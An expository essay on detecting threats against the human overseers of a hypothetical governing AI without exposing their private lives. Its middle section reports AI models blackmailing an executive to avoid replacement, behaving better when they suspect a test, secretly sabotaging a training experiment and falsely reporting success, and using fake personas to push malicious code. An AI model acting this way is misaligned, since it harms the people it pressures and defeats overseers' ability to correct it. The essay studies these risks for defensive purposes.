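# Detecting coercion of the people who oversee a governing AI without exposing their private lives

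## What is the problem, and what is structured transparency?

Suppose a society lets an advanced AI run much of its public business, from tax collection to the power grid, while a small group of overseers keeps the power to correct, pause or shut down this governing AI. Anyone who can threaten or blackmail the overseers can direct how they use that power or stop them from using it. Monitoring the overseers closely enough to detect such threats would expose their private lives and give the monitors material to threaten them with. The question is whether technology can limit what monitoring reveals, so that other people learn that an overseer may be under threat and very little else.

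No government works this way today, and nobody has announced an alarm of this kind. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes a close parallel, in which an AI far more capable than any human institution holds a defined role in government. A constitution limits its mandate, lower levels of government keep all powers they have not delegated, and human institutions can suspend, replace or dissolve it. Rost analyses this case without recommending it. The governing AI considered here would have a wider remit, but humans could override it in the same way.

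There are at least two reasons to give slow and fallible people a veto over a system that outperforms them. The first is that the system may be wrong. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, argues that training may leave a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values, possibly without the model being aware of it, and that people need enough control to limit the damage and change course. The second reason comes from political theory. Rost draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree whenever someone has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere in their lives, even if that capacity is never used. On this view, even a perfectly benevolent governing AI dominates the people it governs unless they can contest what it does.

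*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives two reasons not to rely on the need for oversight fading, as some people expect, once developers get better at giving AI systems the goals they intend (alignment). That expectation depends on future advances nobody has demonstrated, and safety frameworks and regulations require oversight now. The point about regulations is weak when applied to a hypothetical future, since legislators can rewrite them. The point about undemonstrated advances is stronger, and Pettit's argument would still hold even if the advances came.

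Rost adds that a formal override is of little use if the people who hold it lack the practical capacity to exercise it. Rost is referring to the gap in ability between humans and machines, but coercion removes the same capacity more easily. Rost also wants identifiable human institutions to hold the authority to override. That is sensible for accountability, but it also means that a coercer knows whom to target.

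Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that even dictators have needed soldiers and civil servants who might refuse an order, and argues that a workforce of AI systems loyal to one person would remove that check. If "correcting" a governing AI includes changing its goals, then someone who controls enough overseers can take power through a vote that looks proper, without the force a coup requires.

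Nobody could count on the governing AI to notice, either. Anthropic instructs Claude that if a group bypasses the company's official processes, the group's orders are no longer legitimate and Claude need not support its attempts at correction. But a coerced vote appears to follow those processes, because the right person casts it at the right meeting with the right credentials.

### Fifteen overseers

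Suppose a panel has fifteen overseers, and any correction of the governing AI needs ten votes. A coercer must control ten overseers to force a correction that nobody else supports, but only six to block a correction, because the remaining nine are too few to pass it.

With *n* overseers and a threshold of *k* votes, forcing a correction takes *k* coerced votes and blocking one takes *n* − *k* + 1. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1, which is sixteen for this panel. Raising the threshold to twelve makes forcing a correction harder, but then four threats are enough to block one. Because the sum depends only on the number of overseers, making both attacks harder requires a bigger panel, which means more people to protect.

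A coercer needs to threaten at most ten overseers to pass a correction and at most six to block one. Often fewer are enough. If seven overseers already favour a correction, three threats will pass it, and if exactly ten would vote yes without coercion, one threat will block it. Contested decisions therefore take the fewest threats to corrupt, and a system that detected coercion only once it had reached half the panel would miss these cases.

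If nobody monitors the fifteen overseers, threats can decide a vote without anyone finding out. Victims have strong reasons to keep quiet, since reporting blackmail usually means confessing the secret to somebody. But if watchers read the overseers' messages and track their money and families, they will soon hold a dossier on each of the fifteen. Ben Garfinkel, in a 2018 talk on surveillance, recalled that staff at the US National Security Agency looked up partners and former partners often enough to have a word for it, "LoveInt". Those analysts had only private motives, but a file on somebody who can switch off the government's AI would tempt people with more serious ones.

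Automating the monitoring of overseers does not by itself prevent its abuse. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a blog post, describes a hypothetical tax agency staffed by AI whose leaders open investigations into their political enemies. Each AI agent might behave well and still be unable to detect that the leaders chose its target for political reasons. Someone could likewise misuse software that monitors overseers by choosing its targets dishonestly, even if the software worked as intended.

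### Coercion and its neighbours

For the panel's purposes, coercion means making someone act by threatening harm, including the exposure of a secret. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, describes a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off. This leaves the baseline for "worse off" unclear. Suppose a coercer promises to tell the police about an overseer's tax fraud unless the overseer votes no. Reporting a crime is legitimate, and the overseer has no moral claim to get away with it. Some theorists still count the proposal as coercion because it ties a legitimate act to a demand with which it has no proper connection. The same theorists do not count an employer's "do your duties or I will fire you". This distinction is useful for the panel, which would presumably have rules and penalties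 of its own. A warning that an overseer who skips meetings will lose the seat should not be flagged as coercion.

Theorists also disagree about whether coercion requires the victim to give in. Kiener reports that most think it does, while others treat coercion as a technique that can fail. An alarm has to cover attempts, because the useful time to learn of a threat is before the vote, while the victim is still deciding what to do.

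Bribery, deception or an honest change of mind can also change how an overseer votes. *Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate these causes from coercion. It treats human oversight the way security engineers treat a computer system, as something with points where an attacker can get in. It takes four requirements for effective oversight from earlier research: overseers must understand the system, have the power to intervene, control their own actions and have fitting intentions. Coercion attacks overseers' control over their own actions, since an outsider steers what they do. Bribery attacks their intentions, since they act freely but for money. Deception also fits this scheme, as an attack on understanding, since deceived overseers vote freely and in good faith but on false facts. An honest change of mind leaves all four requirements intact.

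In public, though, all of these appear only as a changed vote. An alarm based on voting records would flag persuasion as well as threats, and overseers who learned that changing their minds triggered an investigation would soon stop doing so. The evidence has to come from the threat itself or the traces it leaves in the overseer's life. The cases also overlap in practice. For example, a coercer may bribe an overseer once and then blackmail them by threatening to reveal the payment.

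### Structured transparency

Many fields face some version of this trade-off between using sensitive information and exposing it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of how to reduce it. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces standards, fixed in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with the knowledge. The paper's oldest example is the secret ballot, which makes voters harder to intimidate because everyone learns the count without learning how anyone else voted.

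Their bomb-sniffing dog example is a closer model for a coercion alarm, and Garfinkel works through it in a talk. Without tools, a police officer who wants to know whether a bag holds a bomb can either open it and see everything inside or leave it shut and learn nothing. With a dog, the officer searches the bag only if the dog barks. If the dog is perfectly accurate, the officer learns the one fact that matters for security. The bag's owner can also see that the officer used a dog and hear whether it barked, so the officer cannot easily lie about the result.

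The bomb-sniffing dog model depends on accuracy, as Garfinkel says, because every mistaken bark leads to a search of an innocent person's bag. A coercion alarm would have other disadvantages too. Explosives have a smell, whereas a threat may be a polite sentence that only its recipient understands. Software can also keep a copy of the other things it examines, which a dog can't do. And because a program doesn't bark, somebody would have to build in an equivalent public signal for the overseer to know that the alarm had gone off.

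Trask and colleagues trace the difficulty of narrow reporting to three problems. The first, the copy problem, is that whoever receives information can technically do what they like with it afterwards. An overseer who hands over a year of messages for a security check cannot take them back. The second, the bundling problem, is that the fact someone needs often comes with facts they don't need. A driver's licence shows a doorman a name and address when he only needs proof of age, but a birth date cut out of the card would prove nothing. Blackmail is a bad case of this, because the message that proves the threat often contains the secret.

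The usual remedy for both is a trusted third party that sees everything and passes on only what is needed. This creates the recursive oversight problem, because the third party then knows more than any other potential abuser. For the panel, this is the watchers' half of the dilemma. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) adds an edit problem: whoever stores a record can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. Someone who wanted a particular overseer off the panel could forge a record of a threat against them.

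Trask and colleagues describe what a good design would have to achieve by dividing structured transparency into five components, which they illustrate with the example of a letter. The last column applies each component to a monitor, an automated system that examines an overseer's private data and may raise an alarm.

| Component | What it guarantees | In the letter | In a coercion alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
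| Input privacy | Those who process data cannot see it | The envelope | Nobody who runs the monitor can read the overseer's messages |
| Output privacy | Recipients cannot work out further facts from the result | The writer leaves sensitive matters out | Whoever gets the alarm cannot infer the secret behind the threat |
| Input verification | Recipients can check where the data came from | The signature | The messages really came from the overseer's accounts, and nobody forged them |
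| Output verification | Recipients can check how the result came about | The wax seal | The agreed program, unaltered, produced the alarm or the silence |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the arrangement without the proper authority | A safe whose combination only the recipient knows | No single person can widen what the monitor looks for or who hears about it |

Input privacy and output privacy are easy to confuse, but a design can have one without the other. A monitor that no human can look inside has perfect input privacy, but if it reports "overseer 7, threat concerning a medical record", it reveals part of the secret. Even an alarm that only names overseer 7 leaks something, since colleagues who know that blackmail is a common form of coercion will wonder what the overseer has to hide.

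Differential privacy, the standard mathematical tool for output privacy, gives little help with this. It limits how much any one person's data can change a published result, which suits a census. But an alarm about a named overseer is useful only if it depends almost entirely on that person's data. A group of fifteen people also offers little anonymity.

Verification also conflicts with privacy. Overseers who hear that a colleague may be under threat will want to know why before they act, and showing them the message would be the most convincing answer. Trask and colleagues think this tension is real but that new technology can ease it considerably. They concede that nothing will ever fully solve the copy problem. They think bundling and recursive oversight are more tractable, because modern cryptography lets someone run an agreed test on data without seeing the data. Who gets to approve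 the test is still an open question.

Such designs rely mainly on three technologies. A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a computer, designed to keep its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. A monitor running inside one could read private messages without its operator seeing them. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a bar customer could prove they are old enough to drink without giving their date of birth. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their data. In Garfinkel's example, police compare the records of cell towers near three bank robberies and learn only the names that appear in all three.

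*Security without Dystopia*, an essay that applies structured transparency to national security, combines several such controls in a system close to a coercion monitor. AI systems inside a sealed environment may follow any clue in rich data but can report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators get a limited number of narrow queries, and evidence of serious danger can unlock more. Sensitive steps can require several people's keys. The proposed system looks for hijackings, bombs and bioterrorism, and the essay acknowledges that complexity, reliability and trust become harder problems as such systems grow. A system for monitoring fifteen overseers would be small by comparison, but unusually valuable to corrupt.

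A design that meets all five requirements could still serve a bad purpose. Trask and colleagues call their tools "morally agnostic" and say that one must always ask for whom an information flow is ideal. If someone changed one definition in a coercion monitor, it could report which overseers are thinking of voting for a shutdown and still meet every requirement.

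## Who might coerce overseers, and how?

Ditz and colleagues, most of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, expect three kinds of attacker to attack human oversight: criminals who want a ransom, foreign governments, and AI agents trying to escape supervision. They sort the possible attacks with STRIDE, a standard checklist of six types of security threat. Coercion and bribery both fall under "repudiation", which means performing a forbidden operation that nobody can later trace. If the overseers can edit the system's logs, a coercer can order a victim to delete the evidence.

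Stealing an overseer's login, which the checklist calls spoofing, is often easier than threatening the overseer. Attackers need to coerce the overseer mainly when a password is not enough, for example when overseers vote face to face. Better login security could therefore lead some attackers to threaten overseers instead.

To counter coercion, the paper recommends training (including role-play), a procedure for escalating threats, and secure whistleblowing channels. It calls its list of defences a minimum, and the list offers little against coercion, because an escalation procedure or a whistleblowing channel only helps once the victim decides to talk. The paper also recommends intrusion detection, but that monitors computer networks and would miss a threat made in person.

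The paper's three kinds of attacker don't include domestic political intimidators or colleagues who make threats. Its model does include "superiors", who send instructions to the oversight staff, but it doesn't cover instructions that come with a threat.

### The governing AI itself

The best-known evidence that an AI might blackmail the people in charge of it comes from simulations. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* experiments, published in 2025, researchers had 16 models play an email agent at a fictional company. The agent could read everyone's messages and send its own without approval. It learned from the messages that an executive was about to replace it with another system and that he was having an affair. The researchers didn't tell the models to blackmail him, but they did close off the alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change his mind, that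 his superiors were out of reach, and that anyone who took over his job would agree with him.

In the main version, the models were also assigned the goal of promoting American interests, which the company was abandoning. Across 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 80% and DeepSeek-R1 79%. GPT-4o did so in 15% of runs and Llama 4 Maverick in none. When the researchers removed the conflict over goals and kept only the replacement, Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs, while GPT-4.1 never did. With neither a conflict nor a replacement, no model blackmailed anyone.

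That control condition matters for the panel because a motion to change a governing AI's goals or shut it down would put the AI in the same circumstances in which the models resorted to blackmail. The AI would also only have to block the motion, which is easier than passing one.

Some of the threats were blunt, such as Opus 4's message to the executive: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." In an earlier demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote that the executive had personal considerations that deserved careful thought, and noted in its reasoning that this preserved deniability. A stranger might mistake that email for tact, which would make the threat harder to detect.

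Telling Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. In another experiment, researchers asked the model to decide first whether it was being tested. It blackmailed in 55.1% of runs where it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5% of runs where it concluded it was being tested. Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behavior, but the gap is a reason to be careful with reassuring test results.

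Later results were more reassuring. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the blackmail largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat. When placed in an agent's role, models fell back on patterns from their original training text, which probably included science fiction about misbehaving machines. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%, but examples that also gave the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. A later Anthropic summary, quoted on a link blog by skybrian, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test.

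This does not prove safety, for two reasons. First, Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored near zero after training on scenarios built like the test, but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Second, in a rerun of the blackmail scenario described in the post *From 8B to frontier*, a Claude model refused in all 100 runs while also identifying the scenario as a test. Opus 4 had blackmailed about eight times as often when it believed the stakes were real, so a perfect score from a model that recognises the test is weak evidence about how it would behave in office.

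An AI may also have easier options than blackmail. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment on an AI model and was overruled. In 11 of 20 runs it secretly sabotaged the work. In one of these, it replaced the data meant to alter the model with zeros, then reported success. A governing AI that could fake its own correction like this would not need to threaten its overseers, so a system for detecting coercion would miss the sabotage.

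The closest case outside the laboratory dates from February 2026. An autonomous agent proposed a small change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected it. According to Willison (2026), the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. By a strict definition it was closer to retaliation, since no threat preceded the harm. But anyone who expects a second post is under threat, and an overseer could be in the same position.

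### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026 an AI put sustained pressure on a real person to approve something harmful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It had left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the model's 43 runs were involved.

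In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press one maintainer for approval. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes its complaint to the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

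Mythos 5 lied and nagged but did not threaten, so none of this was coercion. It still belongs in the threat model because the model, while working on a technical task, identified the human whose approval it needed and tried to get it by illegitimate means, without anyone suggesting it. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind. Copies of a governing AI might similarly share the work of pressuring different overseers, though that is conjecture.

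A governing AI's promise never to pressure an overseer would be poor protection, even if it sounded sincere. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They restarted the episode in a simulation just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With more of this information, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. It still attacked in every run the researchers observed with all 16 additions. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in that comparison showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did, although its size depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

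A governing AI would also have access to far more information than the email agent in the blackmail experiments, which could search only one company's messages. If the AI ran the tax office and the hospitals, it could already hold damaging information about several overseers or their families. Nobody has tested a model with that much access.

### Kidnappers and extortionists

Criminals already coerce people who hold valuable digital keys. In January 2025 kidnappers seized David Balland, a co-founder of the French cryptocurrency company Ledger, and his partner at their home. They cut off one of his fingers and demanded a ransom in cryptocurrency before police freed the couple. That May, another gang in Paris kidnapped the father of a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and cut off one of the father's fingers. Cryptocurrency attracts this violence because whoever controls the key can move the money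 within minutes, and no bank can reverse the payment.

An overseer's vote is harder to take by force because the overseer has to attend a meeting and behave normally, so a kidnapper would do better to hold a relative. Bank robbers have long used this tactic. In December 2004 a gang in Belfast held the families of two Northern Bank officials hostage while the two men went to work as usual, then made the men help take £26.5 million from the vault. Both officials were authorized to be in the building, and they appeared to their colleagues to be working normally.

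The methods criminals could use to coerce an overseer already exist, but their motive is less certain. They might want the AI to drop an investigation, or they might sell the overseer's vote to someone else. No one has yet had the chance to try either on an overseer of this kind.

### Political intimidation

Threats against judges and legislators are far more common than kidnappings. In his 2024 year-end report on the US federal judiciary, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that hostile threats and communications against judges had more than tripled in a decade. The US Marshals Service, which protects federal judges, had investigated more than 1,000 serious threats in five years. The US Capitol Police, who protect Congress, reported 9,474 cases of worrying statements or behaviour in 2024 and almost 15,000 in 2025. These totals overstate the kind of coercion that matters for the panel, because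 they include much abuse that makes no demand.

Some of the most effective threats contain no threatening words. In 2025 strangers sent unordered pizzas to the homes of American judges, several in the name of Daniel Anderl, the son of federal judge Esther Salas. A gunman posing as a delivery driver had killed Anderl at the family's home in 2020. Any judge who received one of these pizzas would have understood the threat, but a program scanning the judge's messages would have found at most a delivery receipt.

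Few officials will admit that intimidation changed a decision, so it is hard to establish how often it does. McKay Coppins's biography *Romney* (2023) recounts one such admission, by a Republican congressman who told Senator Mitt Romney that he had wanted to vote for Donald Trump's second impeachment but had voted against it out of fear for his family. The story is second-hand and the congressman is anonymous. If it is accurate, fear decided his vote without any coercer having to make a specific demand, so an alarm designed to detect demands would have missed it.

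### Foreign states

Espionage offers the longest record of governments recruiting people in sensitive posts. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), a study for the US Defense Department, covers 209 people. Coercion accounts for only a small minority of their motives, well behind money and divided loyalties. If overseers resemble these spies, a state is more likely to pay an overseer or find one who already sympathises with it than to coerce one.

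The figures probably understate coercion because they cover only people whom the authorities identified, and a blackmail victim who complied and kept quiet may never have been discovered. Security vetting also tries to exclude people with exploitable secrets before they reach a sensitive post. And spies usually have to keep delivering documents for years, which is easier with a willing partner, whereas a state that wanted to stop one shutdown might need to frighten an overseer for only a few hours.

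Two cases from Moscow in the 1950s show that the success of blackmail depends heavily on what the victim can risk admitting. Soviet intelligence photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy, having sex with men, which was then a crime in Britain. He gave in to the blackmail and spied until his arrest in 1962. The KGB set the same trap for the American columnist Joseph Alsop in 1957, but he refused and told American officials, so the blackmail failed. His written account then reached the FBI, whose director, J. Edgar Hoover, shared the secret with senior members of the Eisenhower administration, so officials in Alsop's own government now had material they could also have used against him.

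States can also threaten any of an overseer's relatives they can reach. By 2018 Chinese authorities had detained family members of Uyghur journalists who worked for Radio Free Asia in Washington. The journalists had no shameful secret to protect, and some spoke publicly, at the risk of making things worse for their relatives in custody.

### What a victim can say

The best statistics on coercion cover threats against judges and legislators, partly because those victims can report a threat without confessing to anything. Official counts are least reliable for blackmail and hostage-taking, where an alarm would be most useful.

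The table also includes insiders. This is still conjecture for a panel like this one, but a fellow overseer, a superior or someone who runs the monitoring could make threats while knowing exactly what the alarm is designed to detect.

| Coercer | Status of the evidence | What the victim knows | What the victim wants | What the victim can safely say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing AI with a secret | Blackmail in tests; use against overseers is conjecture | What the AI has found, but perhaps not whether a person is directing it | To keep the secret private | Very little on any system the AI can read; more in person |
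| Criminals with a hostage | Real against key holders' families and bank staff; conjecture for overseers | The demand and the deadline, seldom the names | The hostage back alive | Nothing openly until the hostage is free |
| Political intimidators | Real against judges and legislators | Often only that a stranger has their address | Safety at home, without appearing weak | Nearly everything, though publicity may attract more threats |
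| Foreign state with a secret | Real against officials and a journalist | What evidence the state holds, and usually which state | To keep career, family and liberty | That a threat exists, if the listener does not insist on hearing the secret |
| Foreign state holding relatives | Real against journalists | Who holds the relatives, and roughly why | Their release | The facts, but the relatives may suffer for it |
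| Fellow overseer, superior or monitoring staff | Conjecture | Exactly who is making the threat, perhaps without proof | To keep the seat and avoid retaliation | Only what they can tell someone outside the coercer's reach |

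## How well can coercion be detected at all?

Suppose engineers used cryptography to build a program that could examine the lives of all fifteen overseers and reveal nothing except its alarms. The cryptography would not make those alarms more accurate, because their accuracy depends on how well the program can tell a coerced overseer from an uncoerced one.

Unless the threat passes through a channel that the program can read, the program has to infer coercion from indirect signs, all of which also occur in ordinary life.

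| Trace | How coercion could cause it | Innocent events that look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual payments | The victim pays a blackmailer or hires a guard | A divorce, a house purchase, a loan to a relative |
| New contacts | An unknown number calls again and again | A new doctor, a journalist, a job offer, an affair |
| Changed movements | The victim meets the coercer or moves the family somewhere safer | An ill parent, building work at home, an affair |
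| Changed votes | The victim obeys | Persuasion, new evidence, a deal with a colleague |
| Stress | Fear raises the heart rate and makes the skin sweat | Grief, poor sleep, coffee, exercise, medication, a difficult vote |

Financial monitoring is better at detecting bribery than coercion, because a coercer who wants a vote doesn't need the victim's money. Voting records can also miss coercion, because a coercer who wants to block a correction may only need an overseer to keep voting no, which wouldn't change the overseer's voting pattern.

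Affairs appear twice in the table and are classic material for blackmail. A program that flagged them would find overseers who could be blackmailed, whether or not anyone is blackmailing them.

### The polygraph

Governments have long screened trusted employees with the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) drew on 57 studies of its accuracy, all concerning specific incidents, typically staged crimes. The council considered the quality of this research fairly low. Its accuracy index can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful person, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The median across 52 sets of laboratory data was 0.86, and the council expected real screening to do worse.

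The committee then imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test that scored 0.90, which is better than the evidence supports. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail, so about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. If they set it to protect loyal employees, only 39 of them fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. The committee concluded that federal agencies should not rely on the polygraph to screen their staff. The US Department of Energy later cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

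Overseers would be easier to question than suspected spies in one respect, because "Has anyone threatened you since the last vote?" is clearer than "Did you ever reveal classified information?" The vagueness of screening questions was one of the committee's reasons for doubting them. But the polygraph responds to fear, whatever its cause. Some evidence suggests that truthful people react like liars when others believe them guilty, and an overseer who had already set off one false alarm would be under suspicion at every later test.

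The committee did think that polygraph screening might deter spies, because deterrence depends on what people believe about a test. This reasoning applies poorly to coerced overseers because, unlike spies, they have not made a choice that they could reconsider. The test would have to deter the coercer, who never takes it.

### Lies in words

People are bad at spotting lies. *I Told You So!*, a study of beliefs about lying, cites an average accuracy of about 54%, where guessing would give 50%. It also cites an analysis in which nearly three quarters of 158 supposed signs of deception had no connection with lying.

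Software that analyses wording detects lies more accurately. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined results from 3,653 models and found an average accuracy of 74.4% where half the statements were lies. Methods in which trained people score the statements by hand reach about 70%, so the researchers suspect a ceiling of 70–75%. More elaborate models were barely more accurate than simpler ones, but only 12 of the reports behind that comparison included large language models, so the evidence for a ceiling is weaker for the newest systems.

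The models performed poorly when lies and truths were unequal in number. When nine statements in ten belonged to the same class, their average accuracy was 83.6%, below the 90% that a program would score by always choosing the more common class. A panel's records would be far more unbalanced.

Loconte and colleagues also found that only 12% of the reports used statements that anyone could fully verify, and that about 42% dealt with fake reviews. Someone who invents a hotel stay has to make up details, but an overseer under threat may not have to, because most motions have honest arguments against them. The overseer can give those arguments accurately and lie only about the reason for choosing them.

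### Fear in the body

A few security researchers have tried to build coercion detection into login systems. Gupta and Gao (2010), in *Fighting Coercion Attacks in Key Generation using Skin Conductance*, generated cryptographic keys from a user's voice and the electrical conductance of the skin, which changes under stress. They reported "moderate" error rates in a preliminary study of 39 people. Gupta, Ding and Gao, in *Coercion Resistance in Authentication Responsibility Shifting*, found that skin conductance changed involuntarily when people were coerced into helping an attacker recover somebody else's account. This is evidence that pressure has a measurable effect on the body, but many other things also change skin conductance.

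*Chill-Pass* (Wolotsky, Husain and Choe, 2016) proposed that users log in by listening to a minute of music they love while sensors record their heart rate and brain waves. In theory, fear would spoil the response and the login would fail. The researchers simulated 100 login attempts with data from five students. All five genuine attempts succeeded, but so did 7 of 80 attempts by impostors, which gives the reported accuracy of 91.76%. That figure leaves out the other 15 attempts, in which the right student heard the wrong music and ten logins succeeded.

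The figure measures how well the system told five students apart. Wolotsky and colleagues didn't coerce any of them because they considered it unethical, so the figure doesn't show how well the system detects coercion. Even a perfect version could help a coercer. If fear locks overseers out, a coercer who wants to stop a panel from approving a correction only has to frighten enough of its members on the day of the vote.

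A more basic difficulty with continuous monitoring is that wearable sensors can mistake everyday physical activity for mental stress. *Electrocardiogram-Based Mental Stress Detection Amid Everyday Activities Using Machine Learning* (Uendes, Antonides and colleagues, 2026) used heart recordings from 127 healthy adults who did mental arithmetic and other taxing tasks, and who also walked, washed dishes and vacuumed. The best model scored 0.741 on the index that runs from 0.5 to 1. During the walking and housework, it correctly identified the absence of mental stress only 42% of the time. It also did poorly on the one social stressor, waiting to sing, when the researchers left that out of its training. Social threat is presumably closer to blackmail than arithmetic is. The participants' average age was 23 and none took antidepressants, so stress would probably be harder to detect in a panel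 of senior officials.

*Are Anxiety Detection Models Generalizable?* (2025) reports that a model's index fell to between 0.59 and 0.62 when it was trained on one activity and tested on another, even though the same people took part in both. Laboratories can control for coffee, exercise, sleep and medication, but *Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring* notes that these vary widely in daily life and that few studies have tried to correct for them.

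*Machine Learning Frameworks for Wearable-Based Stress Modeling in Naturalistic Settings* (Sharma, Janakiraman and Chen, 2026) reviews 34 studies of stress in daily life. In 19 of them, information from the test data may have leaked into the training data, which would inflate the results. One study followed eight Dutch police officers for at least 15 weeks, and its models explained between 1% and 23% of the variation in what they measured. Most of the studies also relied on people's own reports to establish whether they were stressed. That method would fail with a blackmailed overseer, who has a strong reason to hide the stress.

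### Insiders and abusive partners

Companies already use software to detect insider threats, which are employees who steal data or sabotage systems. This software uses many of the traces in the table above, and its record shows that they are hard to interpret.

Most of the research relies on CERT, a collection of simulated office records. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) tested detection rules on a version of CERT with about 1,000 simulated employees. Simple rules produced almost 80 false alarms a day, and requiring corroborating evidence cut that to 6.32. A stricter method produced only 0.42 a day but caught almost nobody. At 6.32 a day per 1,000 people, a panel of fifteen would still have about 35 false alarms a year.

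Detectors that do well on CERT may do poorly in a different workplace. In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) used language models to simulate a month of work, including attacks, at a technology company, a finance firm and a hospital. They then trained four detectors on CERT and tested them on the simulated records. Three classified every record as an attack. The fourth's score, which penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms, fell from 0.955 on CERT to 0.464 at the finance firm. They based their 15 kinds of insider attack on real cases, but none involves an employee acting under threat.

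A coerced overseer might also look like a traitor. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten language models on 51 days of simulated company records, about 96% of them harmless. In one scenario, an attacker tricked an employee over the phone and then logged in under that employee's name. The weaker models detected the attack but classified the victim as a culprit. Some models with equally accurate final verdicts differed a hundredfold in how many harmless records they flagged along the way, so verdict accuracy alone would be a poor basis for choosing a model.

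Commercial products can do much better in favourable conditions. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers judged 80.1% of the 1,088 alerts they graded to be correct. But this system looks for further signs of attack in incidents already under investigation, where attacks are common and evidence is plentiful. Its precision was lowest, at 72.9%, for the first stage of an attack, when there is little context and a hostile login can resemble a harmless one. An alarm for overseers would also have to work early, before the vote.

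Coercive control, in which one partner dominates the other through threats and surveillance, is closer to what an overseer might face. *AI tool predicts patients at risk of intimate partner violence*, from the US National Institutes of Health, describes three models trained to identify victims from medical records. The researchers used the records of 841 patients at a domestic abuse centre and 5,212 others, and all three models were more than 80% accurate. Accuracy alone is a poor measure here, because a program that always answered "no" would be right about 86% of the time on records in those proportions. The 841 patients had also enrolled in a programme for abuse victims, which a blackmailed official is unlikely to do. BOCSAR, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, notes that the methods of coercive control can be subtle, specific to the relationship and chosen to escape notice.

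### 7,800 checks

Suppose somebody builds a detector far better than any of these. It raises an alarm in 90% of the checks on a coerced overseer (its sensitivity) and in 1% of the checks on an uncoerced overseer (its false-alarm rate). It checks fifteen overseers every week for ten years, for a total of 15 × 52 × 10 = 7,800 checks. During that time, a coercer controls one overseer for one week.

On average, the detector would raise 0.9 true alarms and about 78 false ones (0.01 × 7,799). The chance that a given alarm is correct is therefore 0.9 / 78.9, or about 1%.

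The same result follows from multiplying the odds of coercion before the alarm by the ratio of sensitivity to false-alarm rate:

odds after an alarm = (1 / 7,799) × (0.90 / 0.01) ≈ 1 / 87

For an alarm to be right half the time, the ratio of sensitivity to false-alarm rate has to reach 7,799. With sensitivity at 90%, the false-alarm rate must fall to 0.9 / 7,799, or about 1 in 8,700. Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase the ratio by only a ninth, so nearly all the improvement has to come from fewer false alarms.

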